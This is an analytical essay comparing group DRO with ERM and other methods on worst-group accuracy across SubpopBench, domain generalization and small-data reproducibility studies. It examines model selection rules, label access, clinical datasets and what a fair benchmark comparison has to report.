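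Three of the columns behind this average probably don't contain worst-group accuracy. For ERM models chosen without group labels, they list 80.4% on MIMICNotes, 50.1% on CXRMultisite and 27.7% on Living17. In Yang and colleagues' detailed results, ERM reaches only 18.7%, 0.0% and 8.7% on these datasets when models are chosen by worst-group accuracy on the test set itself, and models chosen without group labels could hardly do better. The overview of the results with group labels has the same mismatch, and its Living17 figure for ERM is identical to ERM's average accuracy. Without these three datasets, group DRO leads ERM by 4.4 points and trails class resampling by 0.4. Without CheXpert as well, group DRO's lead over ERM is 0.8 points on the remaining eight datasets.

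Group DRO made clear gains on two datasets, CheXpert and CelebA, and in both one class is much larger than the other. Minimizing the worst-class loss helps in such cases because it stops the model from fitting the large class at the expense of the small one. It can't help much on MultiNLI, whose classes are the same size. But class imbalance doesn't guarantee a gain, since group DRO lost 1.7 points on CivilComments, which also has very uneven classes.

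### Adding group labels in two steps

The appendix of Yang and colleagues adds group labels first to the validation set and then to the training set as well. The score that selects the models changes along with the labels:

- **No group labels.** Worst-class accuracy on the validation set selects the model.
- **Validation labels only.** Worst-group accuracy on the validation set selects the model. Group DRO still trains on classes.
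- **Labels in both sets.** Group DRO trains on the real groups, and worst-group accuracy on the *test* set selects the model. The appendix describes this as an oracle that shows the best possible performance.

| Dataset | ERM, no labels | ERM, validation labels | ERM, both | Group DRO, no labels | Group DRO, validation labels | Group DRO, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 69.1 | 69.1 | 69.1 | 73.1 | 73.1 | 78.6 |
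| CelebA | 57.6 | 57.6 | 62.6 | 68.3 | 78.5 | 89.0 |
| MultiNLI | 66.4 | 69.5 | 66.8 | 64.1 | 69.3 | 76.0 |
| CivilComments | 63.2 | 63.2 | 63.7 | 61.5 | 69.5 | 70.6 |
| Average | 64.1 | 64.8 | 65.6 | 66.8 | 72.6 | 78.6 |

Group DRO's average lead grows from 2.7 points to 7.8 and then to 13.0. The first increase comes entirely from model selection, because neither method's training changes. Given the same validation labels, ERM improves by less than a point and group DRO by almost six. In the experiment by Idrissi and colleagues, by contrast, selection with group labels helped the two methods about equally. The likely reason for the difference is again SubpopBench's narrower range of ERM candidates.

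The published average drop from hiding validation labels is under 2 points across all algorithms and datasets. That average is a poor guide to group DRO, which lost 10.2 points on CelebA, 8.0 on CivilComments and 5.2 on MultiNLI without those labels.

The second increase reflects two changes made together, since group DRO now trains on the real groups and configurations are selected on test data. ERM gives a rough estimate of the effect of selecting on test data, because its training is the same in both settings. Its average rises by less than a point, so most of group DRO's further gain of about six points probably comes from training on the real groups. On MultiNLI, ERM scored lower when selected on test data. This can happen because the published figures come from rerunning the chosen configuration with three new seeds, and a configuration that did well by chance in the search can do worse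 when rerun.

### Giving the other method the training labels too

It is hard to give group DRO and ERM equal access to labels because ERM's loss doesn't use group labels. Group reweighting does use them in its loss, so comparing group DRO with it comes closer to isolating what group DRO's changing weights add.

In SubpopBench with all labels available, reweighting averages 70.8 over the twelve datasets and group DRO averages 69.6. Without the three doubtful columns, the averages are 74.9 and 73.9. On the four standard benchmarks, reweighting leads by 0.9 points, but Idrissi and colleagues found group DRO ahead by 2.1 points on the same four. Neither method is consistently better overall.

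On MultiNLI, by contrast, group DRO reached 76.0% and reweighting 68.8%. The second best of the 20 algorithms was LISA, which trains on blends of examples from different groups and reached 73.3%. Idrissi and colleagues, using a different search, also found a large lead for group DRO on MultiNLI. On Waterbirds, however, reweighting reached 86.9% and group DRO only 78.6%. If a researcher already has a fully labeled training set, the evidence supports trying both methods, since the better one depends on the dataset.

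### Equal trials over a range that may not suit both

Yang and colleagues describe their comparison as best against best, with hyperparameters optimized for every algorithm, but their published search space does not include a weight penalty. For the image networks, it varies only the learning rate, the batch size, and settings specific to each algorithm. For group DRO, the only such setting is the step size that controls how quickly its group weights respond to the losses. The search also omits group DRO's group adjustment C.

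Without a penalty to tune, both methods have to rely mainly on early stopping, and their results on images suggest that this hurt ERM more. Idrissi and colleagues searched a wider range of settings, and their best ones for ERM fall outside SubpopBench's range. In their search, group DRO led ERM by 1.6 points on Waterbirds and 7.2 on CelebA, compared with 9.5 and 26.4 in SubpopBench with all labels.

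The two studies agree much more closely on text. On MultiNLI, group DRO leads by 9.2 points in SubpopBench and 10.4 in the wider search. On CivilComments, where SubpopBench also uses a smaller training set, it leads by 6.9 and 8.6 points respectively. A gain of 7 to 10 points on these datasets is therefore reasonably well supported for the BERT models both studies used. For images, the estimate depends so much on the search that a single figure would be misleading.

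### Clinical data

Medical classifiers are a natural use for group DRO, since a model with good average accuracy may still perform poorly on one group of patients. Four of the SubpopBench datasets are clinical. In MIMICNotes, the model uses the first 48 hours of hospital notes to predict whether a patient will die, and patients are grouped by gender and outcome. In MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, the model predicts whether a chest X-ray shows any disease, and the groups combine that label with race and gender.

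Balanced softmax, which adjusts the loss for the number of examples in each class and ignores groups, is a useful comparison. The table shows results with all labels available and models chosen on test data. Precision is the share of a model's predictions for a class that are correct, and the table gives it for the class where it is lowest. AUROC is the probability that the model gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one.

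| Dataset | Method | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy | Lowest precision | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMICNotes | ERM | 18.7 | 91.1 | 63.1 | 85.3 |
| MIMICNotes | Balanced softmax | 73.1 | 76.9 | 26.5 | 85.4 |
| MIMICNotes | Group DRO | 72.6 | 76.1 | 25.7 | 85.0 |
| CheXpert | ERM | 50.2 | 86.9 | 37.6 | 84.8 |
| CheXpert | Balanced softmax | 75.4 | 79.1 | 28.6 | 86.4 |
| CheXpert | Group DRO | 74.5 | 78.9 | 28.3 | 86.0 |
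| MIMIC-CXR | ERM | 68.9 | 78.2 | 71.1 | 85.2 |
| MIMIC-CXR | Balanced softmax | 68.4 | 77.8 | 70.2 | 84.9 |
| MIMIC-CXR | Group DRO | 74.4 | 76.9 | 68.7 | 83.7 |

Group DRO raises worst-group accuracy on MIMICNotes by 53.9 points, but its AUROC is almost the same as ERM's. It ranks patients by risk about as well as ERM does and mainly predicts death at a lower level of risk. A researcher could get much of the same effect by changing ERM's decision threshold. If p(x) is the predicted probability of death, and a missed death counts w times as much as a false alarm, the best rule is to predict death when

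$$w\,p(x)>1-p(x)\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p(x)>\frac{1}{1+w}$$

About 9.5% of the patients die, so giving deaths and survivals equal total weight requires w ≈ 9.5, which lowers the threshold for predicting death from 50% to about 9.5%. Changing the threshold requires no retraining and no group labels, but it isn't among the 20 algorithms in the benchmark. Balanced softmax, which also needs only class labels, matches group DRO on MIMICNotes and slightly exceeds it on CheXpert.

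With the lower threshold, group DRO's predictions that a patient will die are right 26% of the time, compared with 63% for the ERM model's. Yang and colleagues found the same tradeoff between worst-group accuracy and lowest precision across datasets, and they warn that it is a particular concern in medical diagnosis.

MIMIC-CXR gives better evidence for group DRO itself, because its classes are fairly even and balancing them doesn't help. Group DRO improves worst-group accuracy by 5.5 points over ERM and 2.5 over group resampling, the next best method, while average accuracy falls by only 1.3 points. Overall AUROC also falls slightly.

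No method did well on CXRMultisite. ERM predicted that nobody had pneumonia, which gave it 98.3% average accuracy and 0.0% on the worst group. Group DRO reached 19.3% worst-group accuracy, with a standard deviation of 13.7 points over three seeds, and its AUROC dropped from 93.1 to 79.4.

### When the groups are whole domains

The best-known equal-search result against specialized methods comes from domain generalization. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, gave nine algorithms 20 random trials each on seven image datasets. Every dataset contains several domains, such as photographs, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object. They trained on all domains but one, measured average accuracy on the one left out, and applied three selection rules to the same 20 models:

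- **Training-domain validation.** Choose the model with the highest accuracy on held-out data from the training domains.
- **Leave-one-domain-out.** Train with each training domain left out in turn, and choose the configuration with the highest average accuracy on the omitted domains.
- **Test-domain validation.** Choose the model with the highest accuracy on data from the test domain, using only the final checkpoint of each run. This is another oracle.

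No algorithm beat ERM's average by more than one point under any of the three. Group DRO was below ERM each time.

| Selection rule | ERM | Group DRO | Difference | Difference without DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | 67.0 | 65.5 | −1.5 | −0.4 |
| Leave-one-domain-out | 63.8 | 61.8 | −2.0 | −0.9 |
| Test-domain validation | 68.9 | 68.4 | −0.5 | +0.6 |

More than half of group DRO's deficit comes from DomainNet, where it trails ERM by 7.5 to 8.0 points. On the other six datasets the two methods are within a point of each other.

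These results are only partly relevant to worst-group accuracy. Group DRO treats each domain as one group here, so it doesn't separate examples that contradict a shortcut from examples in the same domain that follow it. A new domain is usually not a mixture of the training domains, so low loss on the worst training domain guarantees little about loss on the new one. Since the batch size applies to each domain separately, ERM also already trains on equal numbers of examples from every domain, which removes one imbalance that group DRO could otherwise correct.

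Colored MNIST, in which the relationship between a digit's color and its class changes between domains, is the dataset closest to the usual benchmarks. Group DRO and ERM both scored 52.0% with training-domain validation. With test-domain validation, group DRO reached 61.2% and ERM 58.5%. Group DRO had an advantage only when the validation data reflected the change at test time. Test-domain validation also ruled out early stopping, which group DRO often needs, so the 2.7-point lead might understate what it could do.

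Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that an algorithm without a model selection method is incomplete, because choosing hyperparameters is a learning problem that requires assumptions about the test data. By that standard, group DRO with worst-group validation and group DRO with average validation are different methods, and a result for one doesn't automatically apply to the other.

### Two validation images per rare group

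*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, by Delzer and Bender, tests the methods with much less data. Except for one small medical dataset, each task has 800 training images, with eight from each rare group, and 200 validation images, with two from each rare group. Both classes contain a rare group in the symmetric version of a task, while only one does in the asymmetric version.

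The tasks include judging a square's brightness when the background brightness is misleading (Squares), recognizing a smile when a watermark is misleading (Smiling), recognizing blond hair when gender is misleading (Blond), detecting cancer in tissue images when the hospital's staining color is misleading (Camelyon17), and classifying follicles by maturity when size is misleading. The table gives worst-group test accuracy when the true group labels are available. DFR retrains only the last layer, using equal numbers of examples from each group.

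| Dataset | ERM | DFR | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 1.8 | 4.8 | 50.3 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 12.0 | 50.0 | 58.8 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 7.3 | 34.1 | 4.8 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 1.0 | 1.5 | 42.7 |
| Blond, symmetric | 38.2 | 35.8 | 39.4 |
| Blond, asymmetric | 40.6 | 41.8 | 43.0 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 9.2 | 23.0 | 53.9 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 42.1 | 60.5 | 75.6 |
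| Follicles | 48.1 | 70.8 | 66.7 |
| Average | 22.3 | 35.8 | 48.4 |

Group DRO beats ERM on eight of the nine datasets, and its average gain over all nine is 26.1 points. The gains on the two Blond datasets are small enough to be sampling error, because the rare test group has only 165 images and its accuracy has a standard error of nearly 4 points. The gains on Squares and Camelyon17 are far too large to be sampling error in the test set.

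But this comparison with ERM is unequal. Delzer and Bender chose the ERM model by ordinary validation accuracy. They then continued training it with group DRO, tried five weight penalties, and chose the result by average group accuracy, the mean of the four groups' accuracies. They did not report a control in which the same ERM model was trained with ERM for several hundred more epochs, using the same penalties, and selected with the same group labels. Without that control, it is unclear how many of the 26.1 points come from the group DRO objective.

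DFR had the same group labels as group DRO, so the comparison between those two is fairer, but DFR was still at a disadvantage. It used one fixed learning rate and no penalty, and it retrained on images that the network had already learned, usually 32 of them. On Follicles, where DFR had 372 images for retraining, it did better than group DRO.

Selection was also noisy, because a rare group with two validation images can only have an accuracy of 0%, 50% or 100%. Misclassifying one of those images lowers average group accuracy by 12.5 points, as much as misclassifying 49 images from a group of 98. Group DRO's best epoch was chosen from several hundred candidates, so some probably classified both rare images correctly by luck. On the symmetric version of Smiling, the chosen model had higher average group accuracy on the test set than ERM (56.3% versus 51.3%) but lower worst-group accuracy.

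The experiments with estimated group labels support the same conclusion. On the symmetric version of Squares, group DRO's average group accuracy was 61.3% with true labels and 64.2% with labels from an automatic clustering method. Noisier labels shouldn't improve accuracy, and Delzer and Bender attribute such reversals to the tiny validation groups.

### What a fair comparison has to report

The three studies all try to compare methods on equal terms, but they equalize different things.

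| | Yang and colleagues | Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz | Delzer and Bender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials per method | 16 | 20 | Differs by method |
| Group labels for selecting ERM | None, validation or test | Domain labels, depending on the rule | None |
| Group labels for selecting group DRO | None, validation or test | Domain labels, depending on the rule | Validation |
| What they repeated | The chosen configuration, with three seeds | The whole search, three times | Neither for the ERM models |

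The last row affects how to read the error bars. If researchers rerun only the winning configuration, the error bars reflect variation in training but not in the hyperparameter search. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz repeated the hyperparameter draws, initializations and data splits, so their standard errors include both.

A reader therefore needs to know the following about every method in a comparison:

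1. **Labels in training and in selection**, listed separately.
2. **The validation set's composition**, including how many examples the smallest group has and whether someone balanced the groups.
3. **The number of trials and the range of settings**, since 16 trials without a weight penalty can miss the best ERM models.
4. **The selection rule and the data it uses.** A score selected on test data doesn't belong beside one selected on validation data.
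5. **The number of seeds**, and whether they cover the search or only the final runs.

A full account of the group labels a method uses can still omit other help it receives. Counterfactual knowledge distillation, the most accurate method on average in Delzer and Bender's experiments, uses no group labels and reached 63.4% on the worst group. It generates altered images that change the model's prediction, and a second classifier decides whether the true class has changed too. That classifier stands in for a human expert and was trained on balanced data. A table that recorded only group labels would put this method in the same category as plain ERM.

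Recent papers meet only some of the requirements on this list. For example, *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* marks training and tuning labels separately but lists the 2019 scores for group DRO, so the search behind those scores may still differ from the search behind a newer method.

Reusing an old group DRO score is riskier on Waterbirds than on CelebA. Published worst-group accuracies for group DRO with true groups range from about 86% to 91% on CelebA, but on Waterbirds they range from 78.6% in SubpopBench to 91.4% in the 2019 paper. A new method with 88% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds could appear to beat group DRO by about 9 points or lose to it by about 3, depending on which score a paper copies.

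### Whether selection should use group labels at all

Hiding group labels from model selection can be an artificial restriction. Someone who can name the groups can often label a few hundred validation examples, and with those labels would have little reason to select models by average accuracy. Selecting models with group labels is then realistic, and the comparison is fair if ERM and every other method get the same labels and comparable searches.

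That argument justifies validation labels, but not the many more training labels that group DRO needs. When training labels are available, the fair alternative is group reweighting, which uses the same labels. When they aren't, the fair alternative is a method that needs labels only for validation, or group DRO with classes as the groups, which still led ERM by 7.8 points in SubpopBench when both had validation labels. The case for label-free selection is strongest when nobody knows which groups to label, or when the groups are so rare that a validation set contains only two examples of each.
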